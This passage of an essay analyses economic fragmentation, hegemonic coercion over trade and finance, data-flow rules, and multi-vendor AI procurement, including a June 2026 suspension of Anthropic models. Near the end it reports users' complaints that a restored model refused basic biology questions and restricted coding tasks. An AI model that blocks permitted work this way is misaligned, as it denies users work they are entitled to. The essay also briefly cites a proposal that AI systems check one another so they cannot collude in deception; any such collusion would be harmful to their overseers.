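Much of the spread comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can replace one supplier's input with another's. In trade models it appears as the trade elasticity, ε. If ε is 5, a 1 per cent rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5 per cent, because buyers can easily switch to home products. If ε is 2, switching is harder and imports fall by only about 2 per cent.

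Góes and Bekkers point out that the standard models of trade, although they start from different assumptions, all lead to the same simple formula for the gains from trade. It needs only ε and λ, the share of a country's spending that goes on home goods. If the country stops trading altogether, it has to spend everything at home, and the income it loses is

loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Take a country that spends 80 per cent of its money on home goods, so that λ is 0.8. With ε at 5, the country keeps 0.8^(1/5), or 95.6 per cent, of its income and loses 4.4 per cent. With ε at 2, it keeps 0.8^(1/2), or 89.4 per cent, and loses 10.6 per cent. The country and the policy are the same in both cases, yet the loss more than doubles. Other values of λ give the same pattern:

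| Share of spending on home goods (λ) | Income lost if ε = 5 | Income lost if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 0.8 | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| 0.6 | 9.7% | 22.5% |

Economists disagree on the value of ε. Bolhuis and colleagues used estimates that average about 6 across industries. They note that a newer method gives long-run values of only about 2, but say they kept the higher estimates to be conservative.

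The elasticity also rises over time, because firms need years to find and test new suppliers. According to research that Bolhuis and colleagues cite, it is 36 per cent of its long-run value after one year and takes seven to ten years to reach that value. A long-run ε of 5 would therefore be 1.8 after one year. In the example, a country that suddenly lost all its trade would at first lose 11.7 per cent of its income, and the loss would shrink towards 4.4 per cent as firms adapted. Long-run estimates don't capture these larger early losses.

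A partial break works in a similar way. Bolhuis and colleagues show that when a country can no longer buy an industry's goods from the other bloc, the price of those goods rises by roughly (1/ε) × ln(1/(1 − s)), where s is the share of the country's spending on them that went to the other bloc. If s is 20 per cent, the price rises by about 4 per cent in an average industry, where ε is 6, and by about 8 per cent in agriculture, where ε is 2.9.

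Estimates of the loss from ending all trade can understate the harm to low-income countries, because many models treat everything that comes out of the ground as one product. This implies that a factory short of natural gas could use gold instead. When Bolhuis and colleagues modelled the commodities separately, the estimated loss more than doubled for low-income countries, which depend heavily on commodities. It rose by a quarter for emerging economies and by only 4 per cent for rich ones.

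A small global loss can also hide large losses for particular countries, such as those that import a scarce mineral. Alvarez, Benatiya Andaloussi and colleagues (2023), in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and Commodity Markets*, found that splitting commodity markets between two blocs could cause large price swings, with critical minerals and some farm products among the most vulnerable. They still estimated only a modest global loss in those markets, because the effects on producing and consuming countries offset each other.

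### What it would cost to split the flow of data

Governments that distrust foreign hubs often restrict the movement of data across borders. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) estimates the cost of these restrictions with a WTO model of the world economy. It sorts countries into four groups by their rules on sending data abroad. Some have none. Some let firms send data freely but hold them responsible for protecting it. Others require safeguards that the government has approved in advance, such as standard contract terms. The strictest decide case by case whether data can be sent.

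In the model, strict rules make exporting more expensive, while safeguards make customers trust foreign sellers more and buy more from them. OECD/WTO then changed the rules in four ways:

| Change in the rules | World output | World exports |
|---|---|---|
| Every country adopts the strictest rules towards all others | −4.53% | −8.45% |
| Rival blocs adopt the strictest rules towards each other | −0.94% | −1.76% |
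| Every country allows data to flow under safeguards | +1.77% | +3.60% |
| Every country removes its rules | −0.91% | −2.12% |

The OECD's summary gives the loss from rival blocs as more than 1 per cent, slightly above the detailed result. Both figures are well below most estimates for a complete break in trade, partly because they cover only data rules and partly because countries' rules already differ so much. Rich and upper-middle-income countries would bear most of the loss. Lower-middle-income countries would gain 0.2 per cent, since many belong to neither bloc and could keep trading with both.

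If every country removed its rules on data, cheaper trade would add 1.28 per cent to world output, but lost trust would reduce output by more, for a net fall of 0.91 per cent. This supports the organisations' claim that an open system needs common rules, and shows how their position differs from a simple case for deregulation.

The evidence for it is thin, however. To estimate the value of trust, OECD/WTO used an online questionnaire completed by 85 firms, 25 of them in Japan and three-quarters of them large. The firms said how much they expected safeguards to raise their sales and their costs, and the model used the ratio between the two. About a third of respondents said they did not know. To produce the published result, the loss of trust has to reduce world output by about 2.2 per cent. If the true effect were a little under three-fifths as large, removing the rules would do no net harm.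 OECD/WTO treat the questionnaire as a starting point for further research, and the result should be treated as equally preliminary.

The study also shows that the cost of data localisation depends heavily on what the law forbids. If every country required firms to keep a copy of their data inside the country but still let them send it abroad, world output would change by less than 0.1 per cent. If countries also banned firms in finance, telecommunications and information technology from sending the data abroad, output would fall by 0.56 per cent. Extending the ban to the whole economy would raise the loss to 4.63 per cent.

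The cheaper version of the law protects against a cut-off, because a firm that loses its foreign supplier still has its data. But the supplier also holds a copy, so its own government can still demand the data. To keep the data out of foreign hands, a country needs something like the expensive version, and even that may fail if a foreign company runs the domestic servers. On these figures, protecting against surveillance costs far more than protecting against a cut-off.

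The model leaves out the argument that domestic platforms may need closed markets to protect them until they gain the advantages of size, as China's did. OECD/WTO acknowledge that some people defend restrictive digital policies on these grounds and that no available model of international trade includes such advantages. Their warning that restrictions may be counterproductive for poorer countries is therefore strongest for those with little prospect of building large platforms of their own.

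### How far trade has split

In December 2023 the IMF put world trade at about 60 per cent of world output, compared with 24 per cent during the Cold War, and the ratio had been fairly stable. But governments imposed around 3,000 restrictions on trade in 2022, nearly three times as many as in 2019.

Countries changed whom they traded with. The IMF used United Nations votes to divide countries into a bloc around the United States and Europe, a bloc around China and Russia, and a non-aligned group. Trade between the two blocs was growing by 3 per cent before the war in Ukraine and shrank by 1.9 per cent after it began. Trade growth within the blocs slowed only from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent. The same pattern appeared in products with no strategic importance, so the split already went further than narrow security concerns would explain.

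Trade between the United States and China changed most. China's share of American imports fell from 22 per cent in 2018 to 13 per cent in the first half of 2023, and Mexico overtook China as the largest exporter of goods to the United States.

Much of the lost trade seems to have gone through other countries instead. The countries that gained most in the American market, such as Mexico and Vietnam, also took a growing share of China's exports and received more Chinese investment. Electronics manufacturers moved production from China to Vietnam to avoid American tariffs, but Vietnam bought most of its inputs from China and sold most of its exports to the United States. In Mexico, an association of industrial parks expected one in five new businesses over the following two years to be Chinese. A study of more than 25,000 companies, cited by the IMF, found that supply chains had lengthened,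 especially those linking Chinese suppliers to American customers.

The IMF called this evidence suggestive because nobody had traced individual goods from China through Vietnam to an American shop. If the interpretation is right, it explains why separation had cost so little by then and why it had added so little security. An American company with a Vietnamese supplier would still be in trouble if China stopped selling parts to Vietnam, and it might be slower to notice its dependence on China. China would find it harder to aim such a cutoff at one American customer, so the longer route may offer some protection, but much less than the fall in imports from China suggests.

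Non-aligned countries made this rerouting possible. More than half of world trade in 2022 involved at least one of them. The IMF's simulations suggest that these countries would gain on average if trade broke down only between the two blocs. Losses in the severe scenarios are so large partly because non-aligned countries have to choose a side.

Barriers have risen further since then. According to the World Economic Forum, fragmentation accelerated through 2025 and 2026 and spread to countries that usually cooperate, including the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and South Korea. In June 2026 the Forum estimated that fragmentation was costing $213 billion to $307 billion a year and adding 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to world inflation. The Forum and the consultancy Oliver Wyman modelled the trade and financial policies then in force, using assumptions about tariffs, retaliation, restrictions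 on services and how much of a tariff sellers pass on to buyers. They supplemented the figures with interviews with business leaders and officials. The Forum's announcement outlines this method but does not name the model or explain why the range is so wide, so its estimate is harder to check than those of Bolhuis and colleagues or OECD/WTO.

In the Forum's worst scenario, fragmentation costs the world $6.9 trillion, or 6.4 per cent of output. On the same basis, the cost so far is modest, at between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent. This is close to the bottom of the IMF's range and to the mild scenario of Bolhuis and colleagues, although the policies differ. The Forum does not expect non-aligned countries to keep benefiting if fragmentation gets much worse. In its worst scenario they lose 10.7 per cent, partly because many depend on foreign capital.

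In most of these models, countries that split into blocs lose trade with rivals but keep trading freely with allies. But barriers are spreading among allies too. If allies also raise tariffs against each other, each bloc would be a poorer substitute for the world market, and the losses would be larger than the models estimate.

### What the estimates leave out

Aiyar and colleagues warn that losses could exceed even the highest figures in their survey. Two of the four studies consider only trade, and the other two include only some of the ways knowledge spreads. Knowledge also spreads through skilled migrants and companies that open factories abroad. The IMF estimates that splitting foreign direct investment between blocs could by itself reduce world output by about 2 per cent in the long term. This estimate overlaps with the trade losses, so the two can't simply be added together, and Aiyar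 and colleagues knew of no estimate that combined all the channels.

Uncertainty about which markets will stay open also leads firms to put off investment. Aiyar and colleagues cite research that found the productivity of British firms fell by 2 to 5 per cent over the three years after the Brexit referendum.

The cost of finding new suppliers is highest at the start and then declines, whereas the loss from slower learning is small in the first year and grows every year after that. A government that judged a separation after three or four years might conclude that the worst was over while the larger loss was still growing.

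However, the models leave out the security that a country gains from being harder to threaten. A country that can survive a cut-off can refuse demands that it would otherwise have to accept, and national income does not measure this freedom. The estimates therefore cannot settle whether separation is worthwhile, and an official who believes that a cut-off is likely could accept every figure from the IMF and still favour a separate system.

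Even so, complete separation makes sense only if a cut-off is both likely and close. In the earlier example, a country that loses all its trade without warning gives up 11.7 per cent of its income at first and 4.4 per cent in the long run. A country that plans the change and stops trading by choice avoids the extra loss of the first years, but it starts losing 4.4 per cent of its income every year sooner, whether or not anybody would ever have cut it off.

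The example understates the harm that the controller of a single hub can do. It uses an average elasticity for everything a country imports, and most imports have reasonable substitutes. A hub by definition has no good alternative, so its elasticity is very low. Building a replacement is expensive for the same reason, but a country that replaces one hub can keep trading everything else.

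## The case for a second supplier only where dependence is greatest

A country can make itself harder to threaten by buying from a second supplier as well as the hub, but only for the few things it would struggle to replace. It can do this without giving up trade or building a national system of its own. The economist Albert Hirschman gave similar advice in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), calling it "an elementary defensive principle" for small trading countries not to let any one great power take too large a share of their trade. In the Macro Musings podcast interview *Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on Geoeconomics and its Policy Implications*, the Stanford economist Matteo Maggiori explains that Hirschman was thinking particularly of Germany, which used its trade with Eastern Europe and Italy to gain influence before the Second World War.

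Hirschman also devised an index of concentration. In its usual modern form, it adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares. A country that buys everything from one supplier scores 1, and a country that buys 90 per cent from one and 10 per cent from another scores 0.82. The index is easy to calculate, but it treats all imports alike. A country that buys 90 per cent of its imported shoes from one neighbour could find other shoes within weeks, yet it gets the same score as a country that depends to the same degree on one foreign payment network.

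The index leaves out how easily a buyer can switch and how much it already buys at home. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) include both in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, and conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying a few inputs while leaving the rest of their trade alone.

### How the threat works

The hegemon in the model is a country that controls something foreign firms want, such as a payment network. Governments act first, setting taxes, subsidies and restrictions that steer their own firms towards some inputs and away from others. They can't change these policies later, because nobody can build a financial system in the weeks after a cut-off.

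Next, the hegemon, which has no legal authority over foreign firms, offers each of them continued access only if it complies with a demand. It may ask for money, a political concession or a change in what the firm buys. Maggiori's example is an American request that European firms avoid Chinese technology for 5G mobile networks. Each firm then decides whether to comply, and production goes ahead.

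A firm complies with the hegemon's demands if complying costs it less than losing access to the hub. The hegemon's power over the firm is the gap between what the firm earns with the hub and what it could earn without it. Suppose a bank earns 100 with access to the hegemon's payment network and could earn 60 without it. The hegemon can demand anything that costs the bank up to 40. If a rival network would let the bank earn 90, that limit falls to 10.

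Clayton and colleagues mainly argue that whatever makes a shared system efficient also widens this gap. As more banks join one payment network, the alternatives for a bank that loses access become smaller and worse.

The hegemon can widen the gap further. It can make access conditional on using less of the domestic alternative, which then loses scale and gets worse. It can also sell cheaply. Clayton and colleagues give the example of China, which may gain from subsidising its exports because cheap goods discourage other countries from building their own industries. In one version of the model, the hegemon sells below cost if it gains more from a political concession than the other country loses by making it. A firm that chooses on price has no reason to consider any of this, which is one argument for leaving the decision to governments.

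### Why each country cuts itself off

In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon takes everything it can. The bank in the example gives up 40 and keeps 60, which is what it would have earned without the hub. The bank's government therefore gains nothing from the bank's access to the hub and cares only about raising the 60.

The government can do that by subsidising the domestic network, which improves as more domestic banks use it. Using the hegemon's network takes business away from the domestic one, so the government's best policy is to ban the foreign network. Suppose this raises the bank's earnings to 70. If every government does the same, every bank earns 70 when it could have earned 100, and the hegemon earns nothing.

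Clayton and colleagues prove that the dependent countries are all worse off than they would have been if nobody could threaten them and nobody had built defences. But none of them goes back, because each is better off than if it had stayed and complied. Departures also encourage more departures, because a network with fewer members is less useful to those who remain. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

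They blame the result largely on countries acting without coordination. In the simplest version, though, an agreement among the dependent countries would not help by itself, because the hub is worth nothing to them as long as the hegemon takes the whole gain. The waste occurs because the hegemon cannot promise to take less.

Complete separation is an extreme result that depends on the hegemon taking everything. In the fuller version of the model, countries still move away from the hegemon's inputs, but not necessarily completely. Clayton and colleagues also find that a government should do nothing when one firm's choice of supplier has no effect on other firms or on prices. Firms in that case already choose the best inputs available, so the government can't improve what they would earn without the hegemon. Intervention makes sense only in industries that affect many others, such as those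 with large economies of scale. Finance is the main example, followed by energy and critical minerals.

### What a hegemon gains from restraint

A hegemon that takes everything may end up with no users, so it can gain by limiting itself in advance. Suppose it commits to taking no more than 20 per cent of the 100 a bank earns with access. The bank keeps 80, more than the 70 it would earn with a domestic network. Its government lets it stay, and the hegemon collects 20 instead of nothing. If the hegemon tried to take more than 30, the bank's government would go back to the ban.

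Clayton and colleagues prove that both sides gain if the hegemon commits to a small enough share and the domestic alternative is poor enough. They suggest that organisations such as the IMF and WTO can serve as such commitments. On this view, a powerful state accepts common rules because they persuade other countries to keep depending on it, which is a firmer basis for those rules than goodwill.

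The promise is hard to make credible. Once other countries have let their banks become dependent, the hegemon would gain by taking the full 40. The model assumes that the hegemon keeps its word but includes nothing that would make it do so. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful governments may have become less committed to the old rules, and observe that China under Xi Jinping and the United States under Donald Trump have used economic threats on a much larger scale than their predecessors. A second supplier limits what the hegemon can take whether or not it keeps its promise.

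A country may also benefit from leaving a hegemon some leverage. Jesse Schreger, another of the model's creators, points out in the Macro Musings interview that a country may want to make promises that no court can enforce, such as a promise to repay a loan. If the lender's country also supplies goods that the borrower needs, default becomes more painful and the promise more believable. A borrower that had made itself safe from every threat might find it harder to borrow.

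### How power grows with the hub's share

When a hegemon withholds an input, buyers have to make do with the remaining foreign suppliers and whatever they can buy at home. Clayton and colleagues calculate how much more expensive the foreign part becomes:

price multiple = (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here ω is the hegemon's share of the country's foreign spending on the input, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers in different foreign countries. The multiple describes an effective price, which rises even if the remaining suppliers charge the same as before, because they are imperfect substitutes for the missing ones.

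For most goods and services, Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6, which means buyers can switch fairly easily. For finance they use 1.78, a weighted average of published estimates for financial services (1.6) and insurance (2.2). A hegemon that withholds 90 per cent of an imported input multiplies the effective price of the foreign bundle by 1.6 when σ is 6 and by 19 when σ is 1.78. As σ falls towards 1, even a supplier with a small share becomes indispensable.

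A nineteenfold price rise sounds ruinous, but its effect depends on how much the country buys from abroad in the first place. To work out the loss of profit from a cut-off in finance alone, Clayton and colleagues' measure reduces to:

loss = (β/(1 − β)) × F × (1/(1 − ς)) × ln(1 − R + R × (1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1)))

F is the share of firms' spending that goes on finance, and R is the share of that finance that comes from abroad. The elasticity between home and foreign finance, ς, is set at half of σ, or 0.89, because home services are a worse substitute for foreign ones than foreign services are for each other. Returns to scale, β, are set at 0.8, so β/(1 − β) is 4 and a 1 per cent rise in firms' costs reduces profits by about 4 per cent.

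Take an invented country that spends 5 per cent of its money on finance and buys a fifth of that finance abroad. These shares are close to the international averages in Clayton and colleagues' data, which are 5 and 17 per cent. If the hub supplies 90 per cent of the foreign finance, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The term (1 − ω)^((ς − 1)/(σ − 1)) is 0.1^(−0.141), or 1.384.
2. The expression inside the logarithm is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.384, or 1.077, and its logarithm is 0.074.
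3. Dividing by 1 − ς, which is 0.11, gives 0.672.
4. Multiplying by 0.05 and by 4 gives 0.134.

The result is in log points, which for small numbers are close to percentages: a loss of 0.134 log points means that profits fall by about 13 per cent. Other shares give these results:

| Hub's share of foreign finance | Price multiple (σ = 1.78) | Loss of profit in log points | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
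| 99% | 366 | 0.31 | 26% |
| 90% | 19 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 80% | 7.9 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.04 | 4% |

### Whether the last ten per cent matters so much

Clayton and colleagues claim that the United States and its allies would suffer an "enormous loss of power" if their share of the world's finance fell from 90 to 80 per cent. They add that an alternative provider with a tenth of the market is enough for a small or medium-sized economy to withstand much of the coercion.

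In the example, the fall in the hub's market share from 90 to 80 per cent reduces its power by about a third, which supports their view that power isn't proportional to share. But the reduction isn't enormous, since the hub can still destroy 9 per cent of the country's profits. The earlier fall from 99 to 90 per cent reduces the hub's power by more than half, so the first real alternative matters most. Hirschman's index wouldn't show this, because it falls by similar amounts in the two steps, from 0.98 to 0.82 and then to 0.68.

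The second supplier gains little power of its own. With a tenth of the foreign market, it could reduce profits by only about half a per cent if it withdrew alone. A country that diversifies this way therefore doesn't replace one controlling supplier with another, unless the two act together.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that home services are a poor replacement for foreign ones. If they were as good a replacement as another foreign supplier, so that ς equalled σ, the loss would be about 0.057 log points at a 99 per cent share, 0.051 at 90 and 0.045 at 80. Reducing the share from 90 to 80 per cent would then cut the hub's power by only 12 per cent, and the steep part of the curve would almost disappear. The result also depends on σ, the elasticity between foreign suppliers. If σ were 3 and ς were still half of σ, the loss at a 90 per cent share would be 0.037 log points instead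 of 0.134. Clayton and colleagues show how their own estimates change with different elasticities.

The claim is therefore most convincing when a hub has almost the whole market and the domestic replacement is poor. It is less convincing for finance as a whole, where the United States and its allies supply on average 78 per cent of what countries buy abroad. That share is already past the steepest part of the curve, and losing another ten percentage points would reduce their power by about a quarter. However, Clayton and colleagues suspect that within their broad category of finance and insurance, crucial services such as international payments are more concentrated, so an alternative there would make more difference.

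### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

Clayton and colleagues use trade and production data for 2019 to estimate how much profit firms in each country would lose if the United States or China, acting alone or with allies, cut them off. They count the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada, Switzerland, South Korea and several others as American allies, and Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran as Chinese allies.

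The table gives some of their estimates in hundredths of a log point, which are roughly percentages of profit. The numbers in brackets are the part that comes from finance.

| Country threatened | United States alone | United States and allies | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 13.8 (3.8) | 25.7 (8.2) | 2.9 (0.1) |
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 (4.6) | 37.2 (26.6) | 4.9 (1.1) |
| Singapore | 6.2 (2.1) | 34.0 (13.6) | 7.8 (3.1) |
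| Vietnam | 1.4 (0.3) | 12.0 (1.4) | 6.8 (0.1) |
| India | 1.3 (0.4) | 4.9 (1.0) | 1.7 (0.1) |
| Russia | 0.8 (0.3) | 7.9 (1.9) | 1.8 (0.1) |

They summarise American power as relying on finance and Chinese power as relying on manufacturing. The claim about China is clearly right, since finance adds almost nothing to its power outside a few financial centres. The claim about America needs qualifying, because finance accounts for more than half of American power over only four of the 36 countries they list: the United Arab Emirates, Britain, Thailand and Romania. For a typical country on the list, the share is about 30 per cent, which is still large for an industry that takes about 5 per cent of spending.

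A country that wants to reduce its exposure can therefore achieve more per dollar by diversifying its finance than its other imports. The United States and its allies supply on average 78 per cent of foreign finance and 54 per cent of other imports. At those shares, a simplified formula from Clayton and colleagues implies that moving a dollar of spending away from their finance reduces their power about 13 times as much as moving it away from their other exports. In an earlier version of the paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) recommended diversifying only the key sectors that hegemons control, which would keep overall fragmentation low.

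The United States needs its allies for most of this power, because alone it supplies an average of only 22 per cent of the finance that countries buy abroad. A country that fears American sanctions gets little protection from using a European bank as a second supplier if that bank would go along with an American cut-off, as SWIFT did over Iran in 2018.

The estimates probably understate China's power over particular products. Clayton and colleagues group goods into broad categories, which hide a country's near-total dependence on China for one mineral among thousands of goods with many suppliers. They mention rare earths as a possible example, but trade data and elasticities for such narrow categories are poor. The estimates also leave out most indirect dependence, such as reliance on the Chinese parts in Vietnamese exports. This dependence weakens the "China + 1" rule that companies should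 have at least one supplier outside China.

The measure describes the medium term, when firms have time to rearrange their purchases but countries don't have time to build new industries. A sudden cut-off would hurt more in the first months. The measure is also based on what a country spends on each supplier in normal times, so it leaves out any protection from a supplier held in reserve. A standby contract may offer more protection than its share of spending suggests if it has been tested, but it may offer none if it hasn't.

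### Russia after 2014

Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia then tried to prepare for a financial cut-off by developing its own system for messages between banks, SPFS. China was building its own cross-border payment system, CIPS, which other countries can join.

In Clayton and colleagues' preferred data, the United States and its allies supplied about 93 per cent of the finance Russia bought abroad before 2014, and their share later fell to about 84 per cent. Their estimated financial power over Russia roughly halved. Clayton and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had less effect than supporters hoped.

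Changing suppliers explains only part of the fall. In the worked example, a fall from 93 to 84 per cent reduces the hub's power by about a third if the country keeps buying the same share of its finance abroad. The rest came from Russia buying less foreign finance altogether, which is closer to building a separate system than to finding a second supplier.

The data are also weak. Four ways of compiling the figures give different trends. In one, the allies' share hardly changes. In another, based on Russia's own reports, their sales to Russia drop to zero, probably because reports are missing. Russia and China also have little interest in disclosing payments between them. Clayton and colleagues call the evidence "not conclusive", but think Russia's dependence probably fell.

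Even if the estimate is right, finance made up less than a quarter of what the American group could do to Russia in 2019, as measured by the total in the table above.

### What a second supplier leaves exposed

Clayton and colleagues model only the leverage that comes from threatening to withdraw access. A country that moves a tenth of its payments to another network weakens the main network's threat to cut it off, but the main network's controller can still read the other nine-tenths. What the controller sees falls only in proportion to the payments moved, so a small shift doesn't bring an outsized reduction. The second network also exposes the payments it carries to another government. To limit surveillance, a country gains most by moving its most sensitive payments first.

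The model also has only one hegemon at a time. A country whose two suppliers belong to rival powers may face demands from both, and each power may insist that the country drop the other's supplier. Clayton and colleagues leave competition between hegemons to future research.

### When the protection is worth its price

A second supplier is like insurance. The country pays a premium every year, in higher prices or worse service, to avoid a loss that may never come. Suppose a cut-off would cost 10 per cent of a year's output, and the insurance would prevent the whole loss. On average, the premium is worth paying if it is less than 10 per cent of output multiplied by the yearly risk of a cut-off. Estimates of what fragmentation would cost the world range from 0.2 to 7 per cent of output. A premium of 0.2 per cent is worth paying if the yearly risk is above 2 per cent, but a premium of 7 per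 cent is worth paying only if the risk is above 70 per cent.

Those two premiums come from studies of whole economies splitting apart, so they only illustrate a cheap defence and an expensive one. The worked example estimates what a second supplier in one industry might cost. Foreign finance accounts for 1 per cent of firms' spending, so a country that moves ten percentage points of its foreign finance to another supplier diverts only 0.1 per cent of firms' spending. Suppose every dollar diverted costs the country another dollar in subsidies and worse service, and that a cut-off would last a year. In the model, profits are about a fifth of national income and the hegemon can't reduce the rest, so the percentage effect on income is about a fifth of the percentage effect on profits.

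On those assumptions, reducing the hub's share from 99 to 90 per cent is worth the cost if the risk of a cut-off is above about 3 per cent a year. That threshold rises to about 10 per cent for a reduction from 90 to 80 per cent, and to about 40 per cent for a reduction from 50 to 40 per cent. The exact thresholds depend on invented prices and uncertain elasticities, but their order would be the same at any reasonable price. A country with a limited budget should find a first alternative to each of its hubs before it looks for a third or fourth supplier for any of them.

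These thresholds are based only on actual cut-offs, so they understate the value of protection. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the hegemon never has to carry out its threat, because it asks for no more than firms are willing to give up. The country still loses by complying, possibly every year, even though its access is never interrupted. A government deciding how much protection to buy should therefore estimate how often it will face demands it would like to refuse.

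## The case for using AI models from several vendors

A company or public body that relies on one AI model can pay for a second supplier before it needs one. Supporters give two reasons for doing so. If a vendor withdraws its model, the customer can switch to another, and if a model has a hidden fault, customers who use a different one may avoid it. The second reason comes from an argument about Microsoft Windows that predates modern AI.

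### Monoculture in software

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that nearly all the world's desktop computers ran Windows, so an attacker who could break into one could break into nearly all of them. They called this a monoculture, meaning that many users rely on the same or very similar systems, so one fault reaches them all. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Geer later wrote in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* that the group had invented nothing and that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably been the first to use the word this way, in 1997.

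The danger in 2003 came mainly from worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. Suppose an infected machine contacts ten others at random before somebody cleans it. If 95 per cent of machines run the system that the worm can enter, each infection causes 9.5 more. If two systems each run on half the machines, a worm that can enter only one of them leaves the other half safe, but each infection still causes five more and the worm spreads quickly. The outbreak dies out only if the vulnerable system's share is below 10 per cent.

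Geer and his colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the machines in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted Microsoft to publish its technical interfaces and offer its Office programs on rival systems, because customers can't easily switch systems if they can't take their documents with them. The trade association that published the paper included Microsoft's competitors, which gave critics a reason to distrust the paper.

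A single supplier can do widespread harm by accident. CrowdStrike frequently updates its security software, which runs deep inside the operating system. On 19 July 2024, one faulty update made Windows machines crash and fail to restart. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and broadcasters lost systems they depended on.

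Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. A 50 per cent cap on any supplier's market share would not have prevented this. Many large organisations had installed CrowdStrike's software on most of their computers, and other companies' use of different products did not help an airline in that position. An organisation's ability to keep operating depends more on its own reliance on a supplier than on that supplier's market share.

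AI models resemble CrowdStrike's software more than the Windows of 2003. When a vendor changes or withdraws a model, the change reaches all its online users at about the same time. Nothing has to spread from machine to machine, so there is no threshold below which an outbreak dies out. Moving half of an organisation's work to another vendor protects about half of the organisation's work from the first vendor's changes.

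### Who recommends several vendors

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that banks depend on a few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and trained models, and that a disruption at one of them could affect the whole financial system. The Bank of England raised a similar concern in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), particularly about services that firms could not quickly move to another provider, such as AI models that deal with customers. It also warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

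Neither body tells banks to buy from two AI vendors. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to assess how concentrated their technology suppliers are and to have a plan for leaving the important ones. A bank can meet the second requirement with a written plan, which costs much less than a working alternative but would help much less if a vendor cut off access.

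Governments have written similar aims into their purchasing rules. In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told US agencies to avoid lock-in, which is dependence on a supplier that has become too expensive to leave. The office asked for contract terms that cover moving data and models, sharing knowledge and clear pricing. These terms make a later switch cheaper, but they don't require an agency to have an alternative available.

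Some safety researchers want several models so that each can be checked against the others. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler argues that people could use very capable AI systems more safely by setting several of them to check and compete with one another, because systems with different training and different information would be less able to coordinate a deception. This case for comparison and partition depends on whether models from different vendors fail in different ways, whereas a standby only has to be available when the first model isn't.

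Businesses have a reasonable choice of vendors. Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and relied partly on a survey of American buyers, so the figures may overstate Anthropic's share. They are also a year old, and shares change quickly; Menlo estimated that OpenAI had half the market in 2023.

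Those shares give a score of about 0.28 on Hirschman's index, roughly what three or four vendors of equal size would produce. No single company is a hub for the whole market the way SWIFT is for payment messages. But all three companies are American, so the score rises to at least 0.77 if the index counts governments instead of vendors.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 export-control directive tested both kinds of concentration. Anthropic received it at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the model stopped replying at 9.59 p.m. Customers therefore had less than five hours' notice, even if they heard about the order at once.

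The order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreign nationals, so American customers lost access too.

Most users had an easy substitute because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and the model they had used the week before still worked. Willison got an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model that the order did not cover. Customers of OpenAI or Google could also carry on as usual.

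The customers most likely to have trouble were those whose software adopted Anthropic's newest model automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to look for such software among their sales tools, coding environments and automated agents. It also warned against moving work to Opus 4.8 without checking whether customer contracts, data rules or industry regulations required a review first. Approving a substitute may take weeks, even if it is available within minutes.

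It is harder to say whether anything could replace Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which only selected organisations could use. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software flaws that had alarmed the government. But it had earlier presented models of this class as exceptionally capable and dangerous. In *Who pulls the plug* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the two positions difficult to reconcile. Other models could probably replace Mythos 5 for finding the simple flaws in that demonstration, but probably not for the hardest work.

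On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected users, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with new safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that these sent some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, and that users complained the model also refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in early June therefore had to test it again in July.

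A second American vendor would have been enough to get a customer through those eighteen days, but it would have helped much less if the government had gone further. Anthropic warned that the standard behind the order would stop nearly all new models from every leading developer, since no company can make a model whose safeguards resist every attempt to bypass them. The government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their general release in July. Foreign customers can choose among several American vendors, but the same export law applies to all of them.

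Mishcon de Reya points out that no British model competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and that most contracts let an AI vendor suspend its service to comply with the law. A British customer that lost money in June probably had little chance of compensation. To guard against both Anthropic and the US government, the customer would have needed a model from a vendor outside the United States, or downloaded weights running on computers outside American control.

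### The Pentagon replaces Claude

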